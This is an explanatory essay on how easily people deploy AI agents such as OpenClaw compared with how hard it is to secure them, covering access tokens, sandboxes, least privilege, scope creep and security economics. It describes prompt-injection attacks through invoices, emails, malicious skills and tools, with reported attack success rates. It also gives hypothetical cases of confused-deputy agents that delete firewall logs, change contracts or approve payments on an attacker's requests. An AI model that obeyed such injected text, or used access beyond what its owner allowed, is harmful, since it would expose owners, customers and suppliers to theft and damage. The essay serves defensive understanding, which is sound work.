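# The Gap Between Deploying AI Agents and Securing Them

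## What an AI agent can reach and what securing it involves

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions through software tools with limited human intervention. People use agents to sort mail, write code, keep calendars and make payments. Anyone who can follow a short set of instructions can now have one running within minutes. Securing an agent takes some knowledge of accounts, permissions and networks, because the owner has to limit what it can do when the model makes a mistake or an outsider tricks it. The gap between deploying and securing agents is the difference between the agents people can get working and those they can secure.

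### The parts of an agent

A chatbot passes its model's text to a person, who decides what to do with it. An agent can run on the same model, but some of the text is a request to use a tool, such as a function that sends an email or opens a file. Ordinary program code carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which produces the next step. This repeats until the task ends. Besides the model and its tools, an agent usually has a memory (notes and history kept between sessions), credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens it uses to log in) and connected systems (any service, data store or device it can read from or act on).

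An agent's mistakes therefore do more harm than a text-only system's. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) points out that a text-only system that misunderstands a request returns a poor answer, while an agent that misunderstands the same request can delete data, change records or send messages. The agent acts with its user's privileges (or permissions), which are rights to read, change or trigger something in a connected system.

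The example of an imaginary firm with eight kitchen fitters helps explain the remaining terms. The firm's office manager wants an agent to watch the shared mailbox, save suppliers' invoices in a shared folder and message her when a customer reschedules a fitting.

To open the mailbox, the agent needs an access token, a string of characters that the mail service issues so that a program can use an account without its password. Each token has a scope, the list of actions it permits. One token might allow a program only to read mail, while another might also allow it to send and delete mail. An access token is a type of non-human identity, which is any account, key or token that belongs to software rather than a person. Offices used non-human identities long before agents. For example, a scanner that emails documents to staff logs in with one.

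Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its present task needs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes two agents that break this principle. A calendar bot can see everybody's meetings when it needs only the requesting user's, and an email assistant can write to any inbox.

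The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. If the firm's accounting package supports MCP, the agent can look up whether a customer has paid without anyone writing special software. A skill is a shareable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that adds an ability to an agent. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) compares a skill to a standard operating procedure in a plain text file, which the agent loads when a request matches the skill's stated purpose. If the office manager downloaded a skill for naming and filing invoices, she would be letting a stranger's instructions direct a program that can read her mail.

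### Why a model does not reliably separate instructions from data

In a prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. An invoice might contain hidden text telling the agent to send the firm's customer list to the attacker, and the agent might do it. The attacker needs no access to the agent. *Prompt injection*, a page in the documentation for the popular agent OpenClaw, warns that web pages, emails and attachments can carry such instructions even when only the owner can message the agent.

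The weakness comes from how a language model takes its input. The developer's standing rules, the office manager's request and the text of the invoice all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and the model computes what comes next from the whole sequence. Older software can keep commands and data apart. For example, a well-written program passes a customer's name to a database through a separate channel, so the database never runs the name as a command. A language model has no such channel. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, says agents blur the line between data and code.

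Developers do try to separate outside text from instructions. OpenClaw, for example, wraps outside text in boundary markers and strips out strings that an attacker could use to forge them. But the markers are also text, and the model has only a trained tendency to respect them. That tendency has grown much stronger. The same documentation reports a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks, in which 0.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. It also cites published attack success rates above 80% when human attackers adapt to leading defences.

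The kitchen firm's office manager wants the agent to act on some emailed requests, such as a change to a fitting date, so a blanket rule against acting on email would not help. The model has to decide which requests to carry out. When it carries out one it should have refused, the sender is in effect using the agent's permissions. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

### OpenClaw, an agent for anyone with a computer

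OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published, under another name, in November 2025. It runs on the owner's computer or a rented server, uses a model from a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and receives instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. It spread very fast in early 2026. Zheng and colleagues report that it received more than 250,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within four months of launch, though stars are bookmarks and measure interest better than use.

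According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the agent can run any command on the computer, read and write files, use network services and, if given access to a messaging channel, send messages to anyone. The developers advise deciding first who may talk to the agent and then where it may act, while assuming that someone can manipulate the model.

OpenClaw's default settings follow the first part of that advice more closely than the rest. OpenClaw's *Security* calls them conservative. On an ordinary computer, the agent accepts connections only from that machine, and on most chat channels it sends unknown senders a pairing code instead of an answer. But the agent runs commands on the owner's computer without asking for approval, which OpenClaw's developers describe as a deliberate choice for an installation with one trusted operator. The sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which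 files, networks and programs an agent can reach, is also off until the owner turns it on. An owner who keeps the defaults is fairly well protected against strangers who message the agent, but much less protected against a hostile email that the agent reads while working.

### Getting it working and getting it secure

For the kitchen firm, the road to a first conversation is short. OpenClaw's *Getting started*, in the version from May 2026, has five steps and an estimate of about five minutes:

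1. Install the software with one command.
2. Run a setup wizard, choose a model provider and paste in a key from that provider (about two minutes).
3. Check that the agent's background program is running.
4. Open the control page in a browser.
5. Send a first message.

The office manager then only has to connect the mailbox, by logging in and approving access, and give the agent the shared folder. She needs to know how to paste a command into a terminal window and where to get a key. Version 2.0, which OpenClaw's developers released on August 30, 2026, requires even less. It looks for ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions already on the computer, and the owner can finish the setup by talking to the agent.

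The work of securing the same agent looks different. The steps below follow the Directorate's guidance, cut down to the size of the firm.

| Step | What the office manager does | What she has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists every agent, account, key and skill, and checks the list against what is actually running | Where the agent keeps its keys, and which services have issued tokens to it |
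| Permissions | Gives the agent its own account, with one mailbox, one folder and no right to pay or delete | What each scope allows, and the least that the task needs |
| Isolation | Runs the agent in a sandbox, under a computer account without administrator rights | How the operating system separates accounts, and which tools the sandbox covers |
| Logging | Records what the agent reads and does, in a place where it cannot alter the record | What normal activity looks like, and how to read a log |
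| Testing | Tries the agent on a dummy mailbox with misleading messages, and again after each update | How attackers approach agents |
| Incident plan | Decides who stops the agent, who restores the files and whom to tell | How the backups work, and what the law requires after a leak |
| Revocation | Cancels tokens and replaces keys when a job ends or something goes wrong | That uninstalling an agent may leave its tokens valid, and where each service lists them |

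Some of these steps are harder than they look. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has a built-in sandbox, but Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that it covers only shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The agent's file tools and its MCP servers, the programs that give it external tools, run outside the sandbox. A user who turns on the sandbox without checking what it covers could easily believe that it confines everything.

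OpenClaw can handle each incoming Gmail message in a separate session, which keeps the conversations apart but leaves the agent that reads the message with all its tools and file permissions. OpenClaw's developers recommend sending untrusted mail to a second agent with restricted tools. They also recommend restricting how that agent passes messages to the main one, since agents can message each other by default. The office manager would have to understand all this before her invoice filing was reasonably safe. The Directorate and its partners would probably tell her to start with a different task, because they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and her mailbox is full of customers' addresses and suppliers' bank details.

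OpenClaw's quickstart has five steps and its security documentation links to 17 pages, but the difference in effort is smaller than those counts suggest. Several of the pages cover servers that the owner opens to the internet, and the developers offer a single command that checks an installation for risky settings. Fortune (2026) nonetheless reported, from an interview with a researcher, that the remaining problems are technical and that most average users are unlikely to understand them fully.

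Zheng and colleagues built a skill that inspects an OpenClaw installation, scores it out of 100 and guides the owner through repairs. Their two test machines first scored 58 and 62.5, and reached 76 and 76.5 after repairs. The skill did not move the agent to a computer account without administrator rights, because the move would have shut down the running agent. The researchers then gave the skill to ten volunteers with no background in computing. All ten ran the scan and fixed something, and six completed every fix. Those six were among the seven who reported a basic understanding of the repair guides; the other three found the guides confusing. Confidence in configuring the agent rose from 2.4 to 2.9 on a five-point scale but was the lowest-scoring item both times.

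The study had only ten volunteers, and the researchers used their own scoring scale. But even with a tool that found the problems and explained the repairs, four volunteers left some repairs undone. The volunteers had more trouble understanding the guidance than operating the software, which suggests that more documentation would do little for the kitchen firm.

### Does the gap exist, is it widening, and does it cause harm?

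The gap concerns people's ability to secure the agents they deploy, but most of the available evidence covers only what they have done. An agent with loose settings may belong to someone who doesn't know how to tighten them, someone who knows how but has no time, or an expert who has weighed the risk and accepts it. Developers can also narrow the gap by building in protection, without users having to learn anything. Version 2.0 of OpenClaw did some of this. TechSpot lists masked credential requests, limits on which files the agent can reach, and approvals that expire when an automation's behaviour changes, but adds that sandboxing remains off by default.

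Researchers can find out whether the gap exists mainly through surveys, interviews and studies like the one with ten volunteers, where they can ask people what they know and watch what they manage to do. Scans, such as those that count OpenClaw installations open to the internet, cover far more agents and show their real settings, but not why the owners chose them. Theory can explain why a gap should arise but cannot measure it.

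Finding out whether the gap is widening requires measuring both deployment and security repeatedly, in the same way. A rising number of badly secured agents could simply reflect a rising number of agents. Agents' access can also grow while each action becomes less likely to go wrong. In *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), Anthropic reports that by May 2026 its agents routinely had enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused them a year earlier. It separates the likelihood of a failure from the damage one could do, and reports that better safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood. Anthropic also employs people to contain its agents, whereas the kitchen firm may grant the same access without having such staff.

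Showing harm requires a different kind of evidence, because a badly secured agent may run for years without trouble. Controlled tests show what an attacker could achieve under known conditions, but not how often anyone tries. Incident reports describe actual losses, though victims and security companies choose which cases to publish. A loss counts towards the gap only if a control that the owner did not know how to apply would have prevented it. Trials of defences help to judge this, because they measure how much a given control reduces successful attacks. Regulations show what authorities require of people who deploy agents, and enforcement records, where they exist, show whether anyone checks compliance.

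## Why deployment can outpace security expertise: the theoretical arguments

There are three main reasons to expect that people will deploy agents faster than they learn to secure them. Owners find out quickly whether an agent works, but slowly, if ever, whether it is safe. Setup tools make agents easier to build without making their risks easier to judge. Whoever deploys an agent often bears only part of the loss when it fails. Much of the theory behind these arguments is more than twenty years old and concerns cash machines, home computers and used cars, so the arguments depend partly on how well that theory applies to agents.

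### Feedback

The feedback argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People put more effort into work whose results they can see.
2. A working agent produces visible results within minutes.
3. A missing control makes no visible difference until an attack or a mistake exposes it.
4. Owners will therefore put more effort into getting agents working than into securing them, even where the two tasks are equally easy.

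The kitchen firm's office manager sees the first invoice arrive in the right folder on the day she installs her agent. She would see the same result if she had also let the agent send and delete mail, which filing doesn't require, so nothing would look wrong.

An agent's owner can go years without a breach and still have little idea whether the agent is well secured. If a badly secured agent has a 5% chance of a breach each year and a well secured one has a 1% chance, about 77% of the badly secured agents would get through five years without a breach, compared with 95% of the well secured ones.

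The first premise is too strong. People who have never been burgled still lock their doors because they hear about burglaries. The argument is also weaker for accidents that an owner notices at once, such as deleted files, than for the copying of a customer list, which the owner may never discover.

Some evidence suggests that people learn slowly even from good feedback. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 participants each made thirty decisions about loans, fake hotel reviews and skin cancer. They could decide alone or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad, and they then learned whether the answer was right. Participants who saw only the systems' names did not significantly improve over time at estimating how many systems were bad. They adjusted their use of the systems in the right direction, but far too little.

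The experiment was about accuracy, not security. The selection of systems also changed between decisions, so participants couldn't get to know one system as the office manager can. But they got feedback on every decision, which she might have to wait years for.

### Expertise

The expertise argument is that setup tools have greatly reduced the skill needed to deploy an agent, but judging the agent's risk still requires understanding how the model, the cloud services and the accounts behave together. If this continues, more and more people will be able to deploy agents whose risks they cannot judge.

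The difficulty comes mostly from how permissions, data and model behavior combine. Suppose the office manager's token allows sending email as well as reading it, the shared folder contains the customer list, and the model occasionally follows instructions hidden in an invoice. Each of these might be tolerable alone, but together they could let a stranger obtain the customer list by sending an email. The mail provider cannot see what is in the folder, and the model provider did not choose the token's scope, so neither is well placed to warn the office manager.

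Zheng and colleagues describe three barriers for non-technical users: they may not recognise a risk, may not know the remedy, or may be unable to carry it out. Their scanning tool helped with all three, but some volunteers still did not finish the repairs. Zheng and colleagues also cite an analysis of 435,207 public posts by non-experts, who often asked for help with security and privacy problems and struggled to solve them alone. Those posts can't show how many other people had a problem and never noticed it, because they come only from people who had noticed one.

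Professionals also find this hard. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of two commercial agent products had relied on safeguards that failed.

A lack of skill alone does not produce a gap, because people can hire someone who has the skill, as they do when a house needs wiring. The kitchen firm could likewise pay someone to set up its agent safely, or choose a product whose developers had already done that work. The expertise argument is incomplete without a reason why owners would not do either, and the most developed explanations come from economics.

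### Who bears the loss

Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause insecurity at least as much as bad technology does. He expected security problems wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when protection fails.

His main example was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. A comparison of four countries can't rule out other causes, but a shortage of money or effort doesn't easily explain the higher fraud in Europe, where banks spent more.

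Applied to agents, the argument is that the kitchen firm gets all the benefit of the hours its agent saves, but customers and suppliers bear much of the loss if the agent leaks the mailbox, since the addresses and bank details are theirs. A firm that considers only its own gains and losses will connect more systems, and protect them less, than if it had to pay for all the damage.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. The US Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), accepted that externalities may lead private firms to rationally under-invest in cybersecurity. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the idea to agents in finance, where one firm's weak protection raises its neighbours' risk. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, modelled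 firms on a shared network and found that their security investment was always inefficient for society. In some cases, a firm's incentive to invest fell as more others invested.

Competition can also lead firms to invest more in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider selling to several competing firms. The firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit, but the provider can invest too little because it does not receive the full value of its own improvements. The model considers errors such as toxic output and bad legal advice, not attacks, and assumes that each firm's accidents harm the firm itself through lost reputation or penalties. The result suggests that firms will invest when the harm falls on them, but in the kitchen firm's case it falls on customers.

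### What buyers cannot see

A firm that wants a secure agent also has to be able to tell which agents are secure. Anderson uses the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to explain this problem. In the example, 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average value, $2,000, so the owners of good cars keep them. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000 and only bad cars are sold.

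If buyers cannot distinguish a secure product from an insecure one, they won't pay more for security, so developers cannot recover what they spend on it. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024), a Bank of Canada paper, reaches a similar result in a formal model in which firms spend too little on security because clients cannot observe their spending. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) compares such a market to public directories of agents and MCP servers, whose reliability varies widely and cannot be observed from outside.

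Specialist tools do not always give a clear answer either. Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis of 67,453 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. Of the skills that at least one of three scanners flagged as malicious, more than 80% were flagged by only one scanner, and 0.69% by all three. Some disagreement is natural because the scanners look for different things, but an office manager who ran only one could easily mistake a malicious skill for a safe one.

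The used-car argument does not fit agents exactly, because an agent like OpenClaw is free and its price cannot fall. OpenClaw's developers compete for users and for other developers who will extend it, and they gain little from security work that neither group can see. Anderson argued similarly that compulsory security in operating systems made work harder for the developers whom Microsoft wanted to attract, and that being early mattered a great deal. He thought "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" was perfectly rational in such a market.

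Buyers may not behave as Akerlof assumed, either. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, participants who saw no quality information, or only accuracy scores, still delegated about a third of their decisions to the systems when nine of the ten were bad. Akerlof's buyers would have stopped paying for good quality, but these participants kept using mostly bad systems, which is closer to what the gap between deployment and security would look like.

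The same experiment suggests a limit to the argument, because accuracy scores helped participants avoid bad systems even though some bad systems had high scores. The scores raised participants' earnings when three or six of the ten systems were bad, but not significantly when nine were. A simple, incomplete label can therefore help buyers, as long as the market does not have too many bad products. A security label would be harder to write, because an agent's security depends on its owner's settings as well as on the product.

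### How much a firm should spend: the Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Their model uses four quantities:

- **v**, the vulnerability, is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more.
- **L** is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that an attack occurs, so vL is the expected loss without further spending.
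- **z** is the extra money that the firm spends on security.
- **S(z, v)**, the breach function, is the chance that an attack succeeds after that spending.

The firm chooses z to maximise [v − S(z, v)]L − z, which is the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends on security. It should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb assumed that spending nothing leaves the vulnerability unchanged, and that each further dollar lowers the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before. With enough money, a firm can bring that chance as close to zero as it likes, but never to zero. In their model, the firm faces a single threat, which its spending does not deter, and makes one decision in one period. It cares only about average outcomes, which rules out catastrophic losses. It already has some security staff and equipment, so new spending has no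 fixed cost.

They then examined two classes of breach function, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where α and β measure how productive the spending is. For both classes, they proved that the best level of spending is always below 1/e (about 36.8%) of the expected loss.

With an expected loss of $100,000, the most the firm could sensibly spend on security is therefore about $36,800. If 80% of the loss falls on customers and suppliers, the firm's own expected loss is $20,000 and its ceiling drops to about $7,400, even though the danger is the same.

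Actual spending can fall by more than the ceiling does. Suppose β = 1 in the first class, and $25,000 of security would halve the chance of a breach. A firm that bore the whole $100,000 should then spend $25,000, but one that bore only $20,000 should spend nothing, because its first dollar of security would save it just 80 cents.

The assumption about existing staff matters a great deal for small firms. Gordon and Loeb note that a firm should invest nothing if the fixed cost is large enough. In the example above, the firm that bears the whole loss gains $25,000 by spending the optimal amount. In the model, it would do better to leave the agent unprotected if it first had to pay more than $25,000 for someone who understood agents. A shortage of expertise can therefore lead firms to spend less on security.

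The second class of function implies that a firm may rationally spend nothing to protect its most vulnerable information. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with L at $400,000, spending pays only when the vulnerability lies between about 0.1 and 0.7. A firm that thought nothing could stop prompt injection might reason this way. In practice, it could also reduce the loss by taking away some of the agent's access, but the model holds the loss fixed.

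#### Counterexamples to the bound

The 1/e bound does not hold for every breach function that meets Gordon and Loeb's conditions, a question they had left open. Kjell Hausken gave the first counterexamples, but he dropped several of the conditions. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, kept all of them and constructed functions for which the best spending comes close to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed the condition that the function's second derivative be continuous, the figure came close to 100%. His functions describe threats that a definite sum of money removes completely or almost completely, so it can be worth spending a lot to remove them.

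*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits Baryshnikov and Lelarge with separately showing that the bound holds for all log-convex breach functions, a broad family. With these functions, each extra dollar spent on security cuts the remaining chance of a breach by at most the same percentage as the dollar before. Lelarge shows that roughly this pattern arises when a firm buys separate protections that fail independently. An agent's protections may not fail independently. For example, a filter and an approval step that rely on the same model might both miss the same message.

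| Breach function | Ceiling if the firm bears the whole $100,000 | Ceiling if it bears $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon and Loeb's two classes, and other log-convex functions | $36,800 | $7,400 |
| Willemson's functions under the original conditions | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Willemson's functions with one condition relaxed | $100,000 | $20,000 |

The incentive argument does not depend on which row is correct, because under all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions, a firm with a smaller potential loss should spend less, or nothing, on the same vulnerability.

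A more serious problem is that firms have to know v and L, and Gordon and Loeb concede that no simple procedure exists for finding them. A firm that has seen no breach may guess that its expected loss is $20,000 when it is $100,000. It will then underspend just as much as a firm that passes 80% of the loss to others.

### The case for a temporary lag

New technologies arrive before people know how to secure them, and the lag may close on its own. Anderson's account of hurried software allows for this, because the vendor intends to get the product right by version 3. Once a product has won its market, its developers can make secure settings the default, which benefits even users who have learned nothing about security. OpenClaw's developers began to do this in version 2.0.

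*Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (Percia David, Mermoud and Gilliard, 2021) extended the Gordon–Loeb model to several periods and found that a technological shift could lower the best level of security spending, so low spending is not always a sign of neglect.

Worries about security can also slow deployment. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) changes the Gordon–Loeb model so that the firm chooses how widely to deploy AI as well as how much to spend on protecting it. More capable AI is more productive, but the firm also gives it wider access, so a breach does more damage. Where breaches are expensive enough, an improvement in AI can lead the firm to deploy less of it. In Choi's illustration, a deployment index is 4 for every industry when there is no security risk. With losses scaled to each industry's average breach cost, the index falls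 to 2.62 in retail and 1.00 in healthcare.

These firms hold back without a regulator telling them to, but they may still deploy too much because they ignore losses to outsiders. When Choi assumes that a breach at a financial firm costs outsiders as much as it costs the firm, the firm chooses a deployment level of 1.84. A regulator who counted everyone's losses but could control only deployment would choose 0.26. These numbers illustrate the model and do not measure real deployments, so only surveys could show how many firms have held back. Choi also assumes that firms know how much they could lose. A firm that cannot judge the risk has no reason to slow down, and Choi notes that competition might push even a cautious firm to adopt.

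The best reason to expect this lag to be shorter than earlier ones is that AI can supply the missing expertise. While helping a user set up OpenClaw, the agent could also choose the token with the narrowest permissions, turn on the sandbox and explain the remaining risks in plain language. If this worked well, it would remove most of the fixed cost that keeps small firms from investing in security, and AI would make it easier to judge risk as well as to build. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also proposes using AI to write secure code and audit systems at scale.

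AI expertise would do less to address the other two arguments. An owner has to ask for it unless developers build it in, and she may be unable to tell whether its advice was right. Having that expertise also doesn't make her pay for her customers' losses. Attackers can use AI too, and Anderson argued that attack is easier than defence in large systems because an attacker needs only one flaw the defender missed. That advantage shrinks if the agent has narrow permissions, because the attacker then gains little by finding the flaw.

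Gekker and colleagues believe that the gap between AI adoption and security readiness is still widening. They point out that cost, integration and a lack of organisational capacity can delay fixes that already exist. Their agenda relies on the judgement of more than twenty leaders and experts rather than repeated measurements, and several of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services or tools.

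### Home internet devices as a precedent

Home computers went through a similar period. Windows 95 and 98 came with little or no security support, and in early 2000 attackers used large numbers of hijacked machines to overwhelm well-known websites. Anderson, following the economist Hal Varian, thought that owners might happily spend $100 to protect their computers but would hardly spend $1 to stop them from being used to attack Amazon. *Information Security Economics* describes a comparison with pollution, in which people who connect insecure computers to the internet, like people who burn coal, do not bear the full cost of doing so.

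Lam (2015) discussed the same problem in newer devices, such as connected refrigerators, washing machines and cars, and described a "critical gap" between investment in cybersecurity and the pace of technology. The precedent is good evidence that a lag tends to return with each kind of product, but weaker evidence that the lag closes, since neither Anderson nor Lam measured how long one lasted.

Owners have more reason to protect agents than home devices, but an agent's access is harder to limit in advance. The owner of a hijacked computer might hardly notice that it was being used to attack Amazon, while the owner of a hijacked agent may lose her own mail, files and money. A washing machine does one job, so its manufacturer can decide in advance what it needs to reach, but an agent's developers do not know what its owner will ask it to do. The kitchen firm's agent may start with invoices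 in one folder and be answering customers and paying suppliers a few months later, and settings that were safe for the first job may be far too loose for the others.

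## How an agent's access grows with connected systems and capability

The kitchen firm's agent started with one mailbox and one shared folder. A few months later it may also have the calendar, the accounting package and the web, and it will probably still have the access it was given for earlier jobs. Security engineers call this scope creep, the build-up of permissions beyond what an agent's task needs. It can happen without one big mistake, because each login and new tool adds a little access. A better model can also do more with the access it already has.

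### Access that comes with the first login

The easiest way to connect an agent to a system is to let it use its owner's account. If an agent uses an office manager's account on a file service, it can open every file she can, including payroll, even though it needs only a folder for invoices. The firm gave her that access because it trusts her to know when to use it, but the agent gets all of it immediately, including rights she may not have used for years. The file service also records the agent's actions under her name, so nobody can easily tell later which of them opened a file.

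An agent with its own account can still have too much access. Narrow permissions cause delays, because the agent stops halfway through a job and someone has to find the right setting, approve another scope and start again. Granting all permissions at the start avoids these delays. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage and overlook the consequences.

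### Access that stays

An owner may think about permissions only once, when she installs the agent. Suppose the office manager gives it access to the firm's bank statements in December to help with the annual accounts. Nobody revokes that access in January, because an unused permission causes no noticeable trouble.

The same mistake can occur within a single day, because some agents check a permission when they start and then reuse the answer. The Directorate illustrates this with an imaginary agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its permissions, and grants broad access at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent still relies on the old approval and can use account-management functions that should need a new check for each request. The attacker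 then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, because little separates them from the first.

Credentials last too long for a similar reason. An agent that works overnight cannot wait for someone to type a password, so it stores a token. If the token never expires, it works 24 hours a day, even if the agent needs the mailbox for only ten minutes. A thief who copies the token can log in without having to trick the model, so the model's training and any filters around it offer no protection.

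The Directorate warns particularly about keys that never change or that several agents share. If three agents share a key, the owner cannot revoke one agent's access without cutting off the other two. Li and colleagues add that tokens can leak through logs and configuration files. *Security teams increasingly outflanked by AI agents* (Jones, 2026) describes a report warning that non-human identities are multiplying beyond what existing systems can track.

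### Access through other agents and tools

Suppose the kitchen firm adds a bookkeeping agent that can pay suppliers. The mail agent has no permission to pay anyone, but it can send payment requests to the bookkeeping agent. If the bookkeeping agent carries out such requests without checking them, the mail agent can in practice make payments, and so can anyone who tricks the mail agent. An agent's effective access therefore includes the permissions of every agent that will act on its requests, whether directly or through other agents.

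The office manager would have to work out that list herself because each agent's settings cover only its own permissions. Some agents also create sub-agents to handle parts of a task, and the Directorate notes that operators cannot always see these chains of agents.

A skill or plug-in usually inherits the agent's permissions, as Li and colleagues point out. A tool may also have permissions of its own, which the agent can then use. For example, an MCP server might log in to a database with an administrator's account, so an agent connected to it could change records that the agent's owner cannot.

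Approving a tool once is not enough, because some tools load new packages while they run, and an update can change what a tool does. A tool's replies also become part of the model's input, so a malicious tool can send the agent instructions. Li and colleagues argue that each added integration makes it harder to work out what the agent is authorised to do. They propose a design framework and did not test this claim, but an owner would need to know every tool's permissions to work out the agent's.

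### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew long before language models that a program could misuse its rights on someone else's behalf. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had also let the compiler write files in a system directory so that it could record statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory.

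One customer told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights, so the compiler overwrote the billing records. *Confused Deputy*, a University of Texas lecture, traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority: the customer, who let it write in the customer's directory, and the administrator, who let it write to the billing file. The compiler used the administrator's authority to carry out the customer's request.

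Hardy's remedy was to use capabilities. A capability here combines a file's name with the right to use that file, and is unrelated to a model's ability. The customer would have had to pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and could have passed one for the billing file only if they already had it.

The Directorate and its partners describe the same failure in a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and has broad write access to the files on a company's devices. An employee outside the IT group asks it to install a patch and delete the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions cover the logs.

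An agent is harder to protect than a compiler. Hardy's compiler received the name of the output file separately from its other instructions, so a programmer could have made it check that name against the customer's rights. An agent's model receives the owner's request and an outsider's text as one sequence, and it may fail to identify whose rights should apply. Capabilities can still help if ordinary software assigns them. For example, while the agent handles a supplier's email, a program could give it access only to that supplier's folder.

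### Least privilege

Tymshare's compiler needed to write to one statistics file but had permission to write to a whole directory. This violated the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder had already set out for both users and programs in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975).

Saltzer and Schroeder favored least privilege because it limits the damage from an accident or error, reduces the number of ways privileged programs can affect one another, and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. They also wanted systems to check every access, and they were wary of designs that saved time by remembering the result of an earlier check, as the support-ticket agent did.

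The principle is easy to apply to a program with one fixed job. An agent's job can change with each message from its owner, so there is no single smallest set of permissions to grant. An owner can grant enough access for every task she might request, which is far more than most tasks need, or she can grant permissions task by task and accept the interruptions. The Directorate recommends granting and revoking rights for each part of a task, which is much easier if software can do it automatically.

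### The procurement agent

The Directorate and its partners combine several of these mechanisms in another imaginary case, about an agent that approves purchases and communicates with vendors.

| What happens | How access grows, or why nobody notices |
|---|---|
| The organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. | It makes a broad grant to reduce friction. |
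| It evaluates the agent's permissions only at deployment. | Nobody takes away what the agent no longer needs. |
| Other agents come to rely on the agent's outputs and trust its actions. | A compromise of one agent can now affect the others. |
| An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses. | The tool gives the attacker the agent's rights. |
| The attacker sends carefully written requests, and the agent changes contracts and approves payments. | The agent acts as a confused deputy. |
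| The logs record these actions under the agent's trusted identity. | The actions look legitimate, which delays detection. |

The tool was low-risk on its own, so a reviewer who looked at what it did would have approved it. The danger came from what the agent could do. Removing the agent's right to approve payments would have prevented the false payments but not the contract changes. Isolating the tool from the agent's permissions would have prevented both, if the attacker had no other way in.

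The guidance does not specify whether the agent uses an employee's account or how it stores its credentials, so it is unclear whether those two mechanisms play a part in the case. Because the case is invented, it shows how the mechanisms can combine but not how often they do.

### Counting the flows between systems

Each new connection also expands where information from the earlier ones can go. If an agent can both read from and write to each of n systems, it can carry information from any of them to any other, so the owner has n(n − 1) directed flows to review. Copying from mail to a folder counts separately from copying from the folder to mail, because one may be harmless and the other not.

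Two connected systems have 2 possible flows between them, one in each direction. Five systems have 20 and ten have 90. Adding the tenth system creates 18 of those flows, although the system's owner may think of it as one more connection.

These figures are upper bounds, because an agent rarely needs to read from and write to every system. If it can read from r systems and write to w, and b systems are in both groups, the number of flows is rw − b. Suppose the kitchen firm connects its mailbox, calendar, accounting package, shared folder and messaging app. An agent that can read from and write to all five has 20 possible flows. If it can only read from the first three and only write to the last two, it has 3 × 2 = 6. That is 70% fewer, with all five systems still connected, and the agent can still file invoices and tell the office manager about a rescheduled fitting.

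Dividing the systems between separate agents also reduces the number of flows. Two agents with five systems each have 40 flows in total, compared with 90 for one agent with all ten. The total stays at 40 only if the agents cannot pass information to each other. If they can exchange messages freely, it can return to 90.

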